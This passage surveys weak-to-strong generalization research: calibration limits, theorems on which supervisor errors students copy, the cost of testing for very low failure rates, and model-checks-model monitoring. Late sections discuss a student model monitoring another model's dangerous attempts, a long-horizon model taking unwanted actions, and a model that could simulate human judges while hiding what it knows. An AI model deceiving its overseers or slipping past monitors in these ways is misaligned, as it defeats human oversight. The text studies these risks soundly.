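A student that makes many errors could still be useful if it reliably indicated which answers to doubt, because people could then check those answers or avoid acting on them. This depends partly on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the items to which it gives 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels.

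Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits on how far a student's calibration can differ from its supervisor's. For a yes-or-no task, their result amounts to

$$\left|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\right| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the student's predicted probabilities differ from the supervisor's. If the student imitates its supervisor closely, $d$ is near zero and the student inherits the supervisor's calibration, good or bad. The guarantee weakens quickly as they diverge. A divergence of 0.1 allows the calibration errors to differ by as much as 31 percentage points.

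In a test of calibration, GPT-2 and Pythia models judged which of two responses people preferred for harmlessness. The smallest supervisors had calibration errors of 4 to 5 percentage points, and larger students tended to be less well calibrated. Training these students for longer on the smallest supervisors' labels improved their calibration but reduced the accuracy that weak-to-strong training is supposed to provide, as both moved towards the supervisor's levels. The largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its supervisor.

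Good calibration is not enough to identify errors. A student that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Good overall calibration can also hide poor accuracy on a rare group. Suppose a student assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right on 92% of common items and 52% of rare ones. If rare items make up 5% of the total, its overall accuracy is 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

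The confidence loss could make the problem worse. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's own rounded answer, the blended label is at least 0.75 whenever that answer is "yes", even if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of zero. A student that fitted these labels exactly would always have at least 75% confidence in its answer, however often it was wrong. Real students don't fit their labels exactly, but the training still pushes them towards greater confidence without evidence that they are right.

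Confidence is somewhat informative. Liu and colleagues' retraining worked better than it would have if the student's confidence had been unrelated to the quality of its training items. Burns and colleagues also found that weak supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated.

Even a very good warning signal can leave too many errors to meet a strict limit. Suppose a student gets 15% of items wrong, and the half on which it is least confident contains 95% of its errors. If people checked all of that half and accepted the rest, the accepted answers would still contain errors on 0.75% of all items, or 1.5% of the accepted half. That is a tenth of the original error rate but still 15 times a limit of one error in 1,000. The remaining errors would be those on which the student was most confident, and the supervisor would also agree with any that the student had copied from it.

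### Optimizing against a weakly supervised reward model

Average accuracy is especially misleading for a reward model, because training an assistant against it makes the responses that the reward model overrates more common.

A simple form of optimization is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 200 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. Flawed responses would make up only 0.5% of a random sample. But an assistant that generates 100 independent responses to each request and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a flawed response about 39% of the time, even though the reward model is no less accurate on typical responses.

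Burns and colleagues did not optimize an assistant against their reward models, but Jeon and colleagues came closer. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences predicted by a 0.5-billion-parameter model. DPO adjusts an assistant to favour the preferred response in each pair, without building a separate reward model. They then had GPT-4o compare responses and measured how often it preferred each model's.

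In one test, the supervisor had learned from helpfulness preferences and then labelled pairs for harmlessness. The naive student's win rate was 61.4%, compared with 59.8% for the supervisor and 67.0% for the ceiling. In another, the supervisor had learned from summary preferences and then labelled pairs for how human-like the responses were. The naive student's win rate was 67.9%, compared with 57.5% for the supervisor and 83.0% for the ceiling. RAVEN raised the student's win rate to 64.0% in the first test and 70.4% in the second.

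Weak preference labels can therefore improve an assistant's actual responses, even when the supervisor is labelling unfamiliar data. But DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so the assistant doesn't keep generating new responses in search of a higher score. The win rates are also averages, and they depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which could make some of the same errors as the students. A more direct test would optimize assistants more and more strongly against a weakly supervised reward model, and check at each stage whether higher-scoring responses were still better according to ground truth.

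## Mathematical models of which errors survive

An experiment shows only which errors a student kept on one test, so theorists study which errors a student keeps in general by replacing the language models with systems simple enough to analyse exactly. Most of these systems predict a number instead of choosing an answer. Their error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, averaged over inputs (squared loss). The theorems apply to language models only to the extent that language models satisfy their assumptions.

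### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Each weak label is the true value plus the supervisor's error on that item. The student can outperform its supervisor only if it fails to match some labels and what it fails to reproduce is mostly error.

Suppose three equally common items all have a true value of 0, and the supervisor predicts 3, 0 and 0. Its mean squared loss is (9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3. The student must give the same answer to all three items. The constant closest to the supervisor's predictions is their average, so the student answers 1 and its loss is 1. The student does better than the supervisor because a constant can match the true values but can't reproduce an error on only one item.

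A student may also fall short of a perfect match because training stops before it learns the error, it has too few labels to learn the error from, or a penalty on large weights limits how closely it can fit the labels.

### Disagreement and the average gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student's disagreement with its supervisor can guarantee a gain. They assume that pretraining has fixed how the student represents its inputs, and that finetuning picks a function of that representation from a convex set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Finetuning only the last linear layer meets this condition. The set must also contain the true function, and the student must find the member closest to the supervisor's function, as it would with unlimited weak labels. They make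 no assumption about how the supervisor errs.

Write $f^*$ for the true function, $f_w$ for the supervisor's and $f_s$ for the student's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(f_s - f^*)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(f_w - f^*)^2 \;-\; \mathbb{E}(f_s - f_w)^2.$$

The left side is the student's loss, and the first term on the right is the supervisor's. The last term is the *misfit*, the average squared disagreement between the two models. The student's loss is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

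In the geometric proof, each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in the set. The line from the student to the truth must make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the student to the supervisor. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been the nearest point. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, by Pythagoras' theorem. In the three-item example, the misfit is (4 + 1 + 1)/3, or 2, which is exactly the drop in loss from 3 to 1.

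Misfit compares two models' predictions, so a developer can measure it on unlabelled inputs, which is useful for tasks where nobody knows the right answers. But it gives only the size of the gain, not how much loss remains. With a misfit of 2, the student's loss is at most 1 if the supervisor's loss is 3, and at most 98 if the supervisor's loss is 100. The developer needs ground truth to find out which case applies.

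The bound also applies to the average error, not to the error on any single item. In the example, the student's squared error falls from 9 to 1 on the first item but rises from 0 to 1 on each of the other two, so the average falls by two thirds. The misfit doesn't identify which items got worse, since the student disagrees with the supervisor on all three.

A large misfit may not indicate a good student. Adding random noise to unlimited weak labels raises the supervisor's loss and the misfit by the same amount, so the limit on the student's loss does not change. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that noisier labels reduced agreement without making students more accurate.

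Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with weaker assumptions, in which the student can only get within a squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth and trains on $n$ weak labels. This adds error terms to the inequality proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the first term is about 0.01 times an unspecified constant. Making the second term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. These terms matter little when the supervisor's loss is large, but they make the bound too loose to certify a very small loss.

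In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. The researchers suggest choosing among several supervisors by the difference between each one's loss and its misfit. This again requires some correct labels. Later work extends the inequality to other loss functions, including the cross-entropy used to train language models.

### Errors along the student's main features

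*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes which of the supervisor's errors the student copies. In the paper's model, finetuning fits a linear function on top of a fixed representation, with a penalty on large weights. Each representation has a principal part, containing the directions that can be estimated reliably from the training sample, and a remainder. The remainder may help a model memorize its training items but has almost no effect on predictions for new ones.

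Their main result concerns the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling:

$$\text{difference} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\left\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w)\,y \right\rVert^2$$

Here $y$ lists the true labels of the student's $n$ training items. The matrix $P_w$ keeps the part of a set of labels that the supervisor can express through its principal features, and $P_s$ does the same for the student. Read from right to left, the expression first applies $I - P_w$, which leaves the supervisor's error, the part of the true labels it misses. It then applies $P_s$, which keeps the part of that error that the student can express. The student copies this part. It may memorize the rest during training, but the rest does little harm on new inputs. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the difference also approximately equals the student's own loss.

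In a small example from the paper, the true value $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's main feature is a noisy version of it, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise, also with variance 1. The student's main feature is $y$ itself. Both representations also contain a very large number of faint random coordinates.

The best prediction from the supervisor's feature is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its error is $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$, and the mean square of that error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The first part of the error is a multiple of $y$, so it lies along the student's main feature and the student copies it. The second part depends on $\zeta$, which the student's main feature cannot represent, so the student does not copy it. On new inputs the student predicts about $0.6y$, with a loss of 0.16. The ceiling's loss is close to 0, so PGR is (0.40 − 0.16)/0.40, or 60%.

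On new inputs, the student and the supervisor differ by $0.49\zeta$, so the misfit is 0.24, which equals the student's gain. On the training items, the misfit is close to zero because the student uses its random coordinates to memorize the supervisor's labels. Disagreement therefore has to be measured on new inputs to estimate the gain. Language models show a milder form of this pattern. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, students repeated their supervisors' wrong labels much more often on training items than on test items.

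The copied error is systematic. The student reports 60% of every true value, so it is off by 0.2 when the true value is 0.5 and by 1.2 when the true value is 3. Its squared error is 36 times as large on the second item, but an average over mostly ordinary items would hide that larger error. One correct label would be nearly enough to fix the error, because it would reveal the factor by which the student understates every value.

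If the task were only to say whether $y$ is positive, the same student would almost always be right, since $0.6y$ has the same sign as $y$. The supervisor would be wrong about 22% of the time. A squared loss of 0.16 therefore does not imply a failure rate of 16%.

The formula contains the true labels, but Xue and colleagues derive an upper limit that depends mainly on the overlap between the two representations, which they can estimate from unlabelled data. They tested this overlap measure with 150 small transformers supervising a larger model on molecular prediction, and with 50 language models supervising stronger ones on language tasks. Within each setting it correlated strongly with the student's loss, even when they finetuned whole language models, which the theory does not strictly cover. The measure could help a developer choose between supervisors, but it does not give the size of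 the remaining error.

### A floor under the student's loss

In the Xue example, the student's loss of 0.16 is the square of the supervisor's 0.4. Two papers on random feature networks show that, under certain assumptions, a student's loss can be no lower than roughly the square of its supervisor's.

A random feature network has a first layer of fixed random weights and a second layer that is trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give the supervisor few units and the student many more. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct data until it reaches the lowest loss its units allow, so its only defect is its limited capacity. The student starts with all its output weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on unlimited labels from the supervisor, stopping at a chosen time. The researchers scale the true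 function so that its average square is 1, which means a model that always answers 0 has a loss of 1.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse the same training procedure with an infinitely wide student. The student learns stronger components of the supervisor's function faster. After training time $t$, it has learned a share $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of a component with strength $\psi$. At $t = 5$, for example, it has learned 99% of a component with strength 1 but only 5% of one with strength 0.01. If the truth lies mostly in strong components and much of the supervisor's error lies in weak ones, a student stopped at the right time learns most of the truth and leaves out much of the error. Without early stopping, the student eventually reproduces the supervisor's whole function, including its errors.

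Even at the best stopping time, some error remains. Write $L_w$ for the supervisor's loss and $L_s$ for the student's. Let $a_j$ be the share of the true function's average square that lies in component $j$, and $r_j$ the fraction of that component that the supervisor leaves unlearned. Oliveira and Paquette's formulas give

$$L_w = \sum_j a_j r_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_s \ge \sum_j a_j r_j^2 .$$

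The shares $a_j$ add up to 1, so the second sum is an average of squares. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and therefore

$$L_s \ge L_w^2 .$$

This proof applies to a formula that approximates the losses of large random networks. The formula matched simulations closely, but nobody has yet proved that the approximation holds for both stages of training. Medvedev and colleagues proved a slightly weaker limit for the random networks themselves:

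$$L_s \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{1 + 3L_w} - \sqrt{1 - L_w}\right)^2$$

This is always at least three quarters of $L_w^2$ and approaches $L_w^2$ as the supervisor improves. When the supervisor's loss is 0.1, it gives 0.0092, compared with 0.01 from the simpler formula.

The floor also limits PGR. If the ceiling's loss is zero, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{L_w - L_s}{L_w} \le \frac{L_w - L_w^2}{L_w} = 1 - L_w .$$

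| Supervisor's loss | Lowest possible student loss | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 99.9% |

A student loss of one in a million therefore requires a supervisor loss of one in a thousand or less. PGR barely changes with student loss at this end of the scale. Between the last two rows, PGR differs by less than one percentage point, while the student's loss differs by a factor of 100.

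In simulations with 16 to 256 units in the supervisor and 16,384 in the student, students came fairly close to the floor. Medvedev and colleagues fitted the student's lowest loss with the curve $1.18\,L_w^{1.85}$, where $L_w$ is the supervisor's loss. At a supervisor's loss of 0.1, the curve gives a student loss of about 0.017, which means that a student trained only on flawed labels removed more than 80% of the loss. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but the researchers had to compare the student with the truth to find the best time to stop training.

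These losses are normalized squared losses in a simplified network, not failure rates of language models. A loss of 0.01 could mean that every prediction is off by a tenth of the true function's typical size, which might be harmless, or that one prediction in 10,000 is off by ten times that size while the rest are perfect. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, and it cannot show that a language model whose supervisor is wrong 10% of the time must be wrong at least 1% of the time.

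### Repeated rounds

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in their model, the loss cannot keep squaring when each round's student supervises the next. Even if one round reduces a loss of 0.1 to 0.01, further rounds cannot continue the pattern to 0.0001 and then 0.00000001.

Each student learns between none and all of each component in the labels it receives. Its predictions therefore never have a larger average square than those labels. The best supervisor with loss $L_w$ has predictions with an average square of $1 - L_w$, while the truth has an average square of 1. However many students follow, the last one is still too small to match the truth, and its loss is at least

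$$\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - L_w}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{4} L_w^2 .$$

If the first supervisor's loss is 0.1, no number of rounds can bring the loss below about 0.0026. To reach a loss of one in a million, the first supervisor's loss must be no more than about 0.002. Repeated rounds can therefore relax the single-round limit by at most a factor of about four. Bootstrapping helped in the chess experiments, but in this model its gains do not compound because every round depends on the first supervisor's knowledge.

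### When the floor does not apply

In the published version of the paper, Medvedev and colleagues extend the limit to pretrained features and to a broad class of learning rules. Even with better features, a student cannot reach a small loss if its supervisor is only slightly better than chance.

The theorem also assumes that the student's output weights begin at zero, so the student learns everything about the task from the weak labels. A finetuned language model starts with an output layer already shaped by pretraining, and it may be able to answer many of the questions before it is trained on any labels. In the extreme case, a student whose initial predictions are exactly correct and that trains only very briefly keeps a loss near zero, however bad its supervisor is. The prompting results on the original language tasks suggest that this exception is important.

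The floor also depends on the supervisor being as good as its capacity allows. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies similar networks in which the supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels and both models have a penalty on large weights. As the amount of data grows, the student's loss can sometimes fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's if the supervisor's penalty and size are badly chosen, but not if they are optimal.

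In some settings, the student's loss falls at the best rate any method could achieve while the supervisor's loss does not fall at all. For example, if the supervisor's loss stays at 0.2 however much data it gets, the quadratic floor is 0.04, and the student's loss would eventually fall below it. Of two supervisors with the same loss, the one with noisier errors can be easier to improve on, because a well-tuned student can remove that noise.

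### What the supervisor cannot represent

Two supervisors with the same loss can also set very different limits for their students. Suppose one leaves a tenth of every component of the truth unlearned, so every $r_j$ is 0.1. Its loss is 0.1, and the floor for its student is 0.01. The other perfectly learns components that make up 90% of the truth and completely misses the rest. Its loss is also 0.1, but the floor for its student is still 0.1 because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. With a perfect ceiling, PGR can reach 90% in the first case but cannot exceed 0% in the second.

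Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which this problem persists even as the supervisor's loss shrinks towards zero. Their target combines a large, smooth pattern with a small, more finely varying one. The supervisor learns the large pattern but lacks the capacity for the small one, and its loss approaches zero only because the small pattern's share of the total shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. The best possible student can reduce this loss by no more than a constant factor, whatever its stopping time. The student cannot reconstruct a part of the task that is missing from its labels, so a low average supervisor loss is not enough for a large further gain.

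A second example shows that the student can fail to reach the quadratic floor even when the supervisor can learn every pattern. By the time the student has learned the small pattern, it has also begun copying the supervisor's errors on the large one, so no stopping time is best for both patterns. The student's best loss is proportional to $L_w^{5/3}$. Ignoring constants, if the supervisor's loss is 0.001, the student's best loss is 0.00001, ten times the quadratic floor.

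*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes students trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that most machine learning uses. It divides the error after training into a mismatch between the supervisor's and student's features, noise passed on from the supervisor, and error from the student's own training. In the paper's linear model, the student filters out much of the supervisor's noise. Filtering does not fix the mismatch in features, so here too, part of the error remains even with more careful training.

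### Too much training or too many labels

Early stopping is only one way to keep a student from copying everything. In the first model in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the supervisor and the student train without early stopping until they fit their labels exactly. Both are linear models with identical features and no penalty on large weights. The student can still beat its supervisor, even though it has no advantage in capacity.

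The student can improve on its supervisor because it has a limited number of weak labels. With 1,000 features and 300 labels, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and training selects the set with the smallest norm. The student then matches the supervisor in only 300 of 1,000 directions. If those directions contain more of the supervisor's knowledge than its noise, the student improves. With 1,000 independent labels, it would recover the supervisor's function exactly and would not improve on it.

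The student beats its supervisor only when the number of labels falls within certain limits. Depending on the noise and how quickly the features decline in importance, the favourable range may be a single interval, every number of labels below the number of features, or two separate intervals with a harmful range between them. Adding labels could therefore make the student worse, then better, then worse again.

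Zeinalpour and Najafi also study random feature models in which the student has more features than its supervisor. When there are fewer labels than student features, adding too many labels eventually removes the student's gain over its supervisor. When there are fewer student features than labels, more labels help, but the student beats its supervisor only if its feature count is above a threshold. In both cases, the smaller of the two numbers determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out.

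This does not contradict the result that a student without early stopping reproduces its supervisor, because that result assumes unlimited labels. Something has to limit how closely the student fits the supervisor, whether training time, data, features or a penalty on large weights. The researchers cite a large study of distillation in language models that found the same pattern. Beyond some number of labels, the students overfitted to their teachers and the gain shrank towards zero, even when the gap in capacity was large.

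### Agreement and conflict with the experiments

The theory explains the experiment with linear classifiers on SciQ particularly well. The student could represent each supervisor's function, so the misfit inequality does not guarantee any gain, and there was no substantial gain. Students overcame random errors much better, as expected for errors that do not lie along any of the student's main features.

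The models also predict that long training causes damage, which the researchers measured in reward modelling. They do not predict when that damage begins in a language model, because the best stopping time depends on the true function.

The misfit inequality implies that a student is never worse than its supervisor on average, but only under assumptions that some experiments may not meet. Jeon and colleagues found naive students that did worse than their supervisors on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. The students may have been unable to represent the true function, they may have had too few labels, or they may have had lower squared loss than their supervisors despite lower accuracy. The inequality also averages over the same kind of inputs that the student trained on, so it doesn't apply when the student is used on different kinds of inputs, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with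 rare backgrounds.

The effect of student size is harder to reconcile with the theory. If a larger student can express everything a smaller one can, it can match the supervisor at least as closely, so neither its misfit nor the guaranteed gain can rise. But on the language tasks, larger students agreed less with the same supervisor and recovered more of the gap. Besides having more capacity, a larger pretrained model probably represents its inputs differently, which may make the truth easier to express and a small model's mistakes harder. Xue and colleagues' account allows for this, because it depends on which features the student has. But it doesn't predict that larger models will have the right features, and it doesn't explain why recovery fell with student size in chess.

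The random feature models also do not capture how weak labels harmed some student models in chess, since a network that starts at zero has no earlier skill to lose. The proofs do not cover training with the confidence loss, because they assume the student learns only by matching weak labels.

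## Whether average gains can support near-perfect reliability

If theory gives no clear answer, a developer can test a trained student model many times and count its failures. This works well for modest reliability requirements, but stricter requirements need proportionally more tests, and someone has to judge every answer.

### How many clean tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose a student gets through $n$ independent test items without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

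$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect score on 5,000 chess puzzles, the size of OpenAI's test set, would therefore show only that the student's failure rate is probably below 0.06%. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. If the student fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials.

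Few benchmarks meet the conditions behind this formula. The trials must be independent, and three million rewordings of a thousand questions are not. The items must also come from real use and be labeled correctly. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 3,000 times in three million trials, and only rechecking those items can show that its answers were correct.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the judge notices only a share $s$ of the student's failures, a clean run limits the rate of noticed failures, so the bound on the true rate becomes

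$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

A judge who detects only one failure in ten needs ten times as many trials to find the same number of failures, and more trials don't help a judge who detects none. A weak supervisor is a poor judge of its own student because it misses the errors the student copied from it. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, copied errors outnumbered new ones by about three to one, so the supervisor would have detected only about a quarter of its student's errors. It would also have marked correct answers as wrong wherever the student had corrected the supervisor's mistakes.

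An AI company can easily run three million queries, but judging the answers is expensive. At five minutes per answer, experts would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. A large company could pay for that if the decision mattered enough, but paying experts doesn't help with questions they can't answer.

Long tasks make the requirement stricter. A model that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps in a row with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To finish such tasks 99% of the time, it can fail on only about one step in 100,000, and showing that takes 300,000 trials without a failure. These figures hold if every failed step ruins the task and steps fail independently. Models that notice and repair their mistakes do better, and if failures cluster in a few runs, more runs finish without any.

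OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Running the old evaluations more times might never have revealed the problem, because those evaluations did not resemble the way people used the model.

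### Limits that software engineers ran into

Engineers who write software for aircraft and reactors worked through the same arithmetic decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

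Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years, and with one input a month it drops to 16 days. A model that advises on a handful of important decisions each month is a slow system. Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program.

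Debugging improves a program in stages, so engineers had hoped to extrapolate from early progress instead of waiting for later results. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. The target, at ten inputs a second, was a probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the data implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

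Even that estimate is optimistic. In the fitted line, each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, mostly because the first two repairs were so effective. The last three repairs in the data each cut it to about two thirds, on average. At that pace, the program would need about 65 more repairs to reach the target instead of 17.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and programmers fix them, so the remaining faults are rarer and fixing each one improves reliability less. For one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure increased by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time increased by a factor of 11.7. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults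 each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Their other warnings apply to finetuned models at least as well as to ordinary code. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a period without failures before the repair is weaker evidence of reliability after it. Retraining a student can change its answer to any input, so each retrained student needs its own series of tests.

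Later assessments are similar. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that scientific justification exists only for claims of relatively modest reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

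A developer can support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free trials, which is feasible on tasks that experts can judge. Many uses of a weakly supervised model need no stricter limit. Reliability is hardest to demonstrate for the superhuman systems that motivated the research, where the tolerable failure rate is lowest and the judges are weakest.

### Checking one model with another

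Hardware engineers often build a reliable system from less reliable parts by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, independently of one another. The vote fails when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If all three models make the same errors, the vote still fails 10% of the time. The table also includes a hypothetical case between these extremes, in which all three are wrong on the same 5% of items and make their other errors independently.

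| Number of voters | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

If voters' errors are independent, adding voters soon makes the failure rate tiny, but if half of the errors are shared, even a thousand voters could not bring it below 5%. Students trained on one supervisor's labels would probably have results closer to the right-hand columns, since they learn from the same mistakes. Using models from different developers may not solve this, because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

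Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish independence at the levels of reliability where it matters most. Suppose two checkers each miss one failure in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same failure once in a million cases. But a developer needs about three million trials to confirm that figure, as many as for a single system with that failure rate.

Redundancy can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that separately designed versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat over a single version. Even a rather inaccurate checker can help if it fails on different items. Suppose a student is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items and a checker is wrong on 30%, independently. The checker will disagree with 70% of the student's errors, leaving only 3% of all items wrong and unflagged. It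 will also wrongly flag 27% of all items, which the student got right. A far more accurate checker that shared all of the student's errors would flag none of them.

Developers could also use the student to monitor a second model. Suppose the second model attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and the student misses one attempt in 100. Dangerous actions then get through about once in a million tasks. Catching 300 attempts in a row would support the student's assumed miss rate, but those attempts have to be like the ones the model really makes, and collecting 300 of them at the natural rate takes about three million tasks. Developers can provoke attempts artificially, which is much quicker, but they then have to argue that the student would catch natural attempts equally well.

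### Aligning a first model well enough

Burns and colleagues do not claim that their scores establish reliability. They write that the trust needed in high-stakes settings will not come from "strong benchmark performance alone", and that researchers also need to understand precisely when and why their methods work. They warn that even a single failure to align a superintelligent system could be catastrophic.

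Their plan requires less of weak-to-strong training than this suggests, because the training only has to get the first model capable of automating alignment research into a usable state. Once such a model existed, developers would use weak-to-strong training, human feedback and other methods to align it well enough to do that research safely and productively. They would check the result by attacking the model and studying its internal workings. The model would then work out how to align much smarter systems.

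Burns and colleagues describe two ways to use the judgement drawn out of the student model. Ideally, the judgement would be robust enough to serve as a reward model that developers can safely optimize against. At the other extreme, people would use the student as an oracle and manually ask it questions, such as whether a statement is true or whether some code contains a back door. Burns and colleagues suggest that a superhuman oracle could help researchers reach a more robust solution even if the oracle isn't entirely robust itself.

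Partial recovery looks most useful for the oracle, which might answer a few hundred questions a year. Researchers could ask each question in several ways, or elicit related concepts, and compare the answers. A 5% error rate would be tolerable if a wrong answer led only to a failed experiment.

The case is weaker when researchers use the oracle to search for a design it will approve. Suppose it wrongly approves 1% of unsafe designs. If researchers submit 100 unsafe designs and the oracle's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is about 63%. Researchers who revise each design in response to the last rejection could unintentionally raise that chance. Some bad advice about alignment may also look sound until the next system is running. Whether a model is aligned "well enough" depends on whether people can discover its mistakes before they do something irreversible because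 of them.

The plan also rests on assumptions that a recovery score does not test. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models have no hidden long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. They assume that concepts such as honesty will be natural enough to future models for people to elicit them, and that these concepts will either withstand optimization or need little of it. They also expect progress to be gradual enough for people to work first with moderately superhuman models, across a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute. The experiments covered gaps at least that wide, which counts in favour of their evidence. They do not take any of these assumptions for granted, and they call for researchers to test them or reduce the damage if they fail.

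### The worst-case objection

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. The goal is to get a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions about how it works. Good average performance on a test can be the wrong kind of evidence that a method meets this goal.

An honest student, which reports what it knows, and a human simulator give the same answer on every item that people can judge correctly. Bayes' rule describes how the results $D$ of a test on such items should change the odds between them:

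$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid D)}{P(\text{simulator} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{honest})}{P(D \mid \text{simulator})} \times \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{simulator})}.$$

Both students would produce the same results, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. A million correct answers would show that the student rarely fails on checkable items, but not which of the two students it is.

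In weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers know the right answers to items the supervisor gets wrong, so they can distinguish a student that simulates the supervisor from one that answers correctly. Burns and colleagues present their setup as a general way to study problems like this one empirically. A perfect simulator of the supervisor has a PGR of 0, and most of their students scored well above that, which is evidence that large models do not simply become simulators of small ones.

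How far that evidence applies is disputed. When the researchers put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, PGR fell to nearly zero, so recovery depends on how easily the model can simulate the supervisor. A future model with long practice at predicting people would fall somewhere between the standard experiment and that extreme, but nobody has measured where.

There is also the practical reply that a worst-case standard may be impossible to meet. Burns and colleagues observe that most earlier work on the central problem had stayed with theory and toy examples. Civil engineers open bridges without ruling out every conceivable failure, but they can first load a bridge more heavily than traffic will and infer that lighter loads are safe. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software allows no such inference, because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when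 some stress grows too large. Language models probably share this property to some extent, as their sensitivity to a stray opinion in a prompt suggests.

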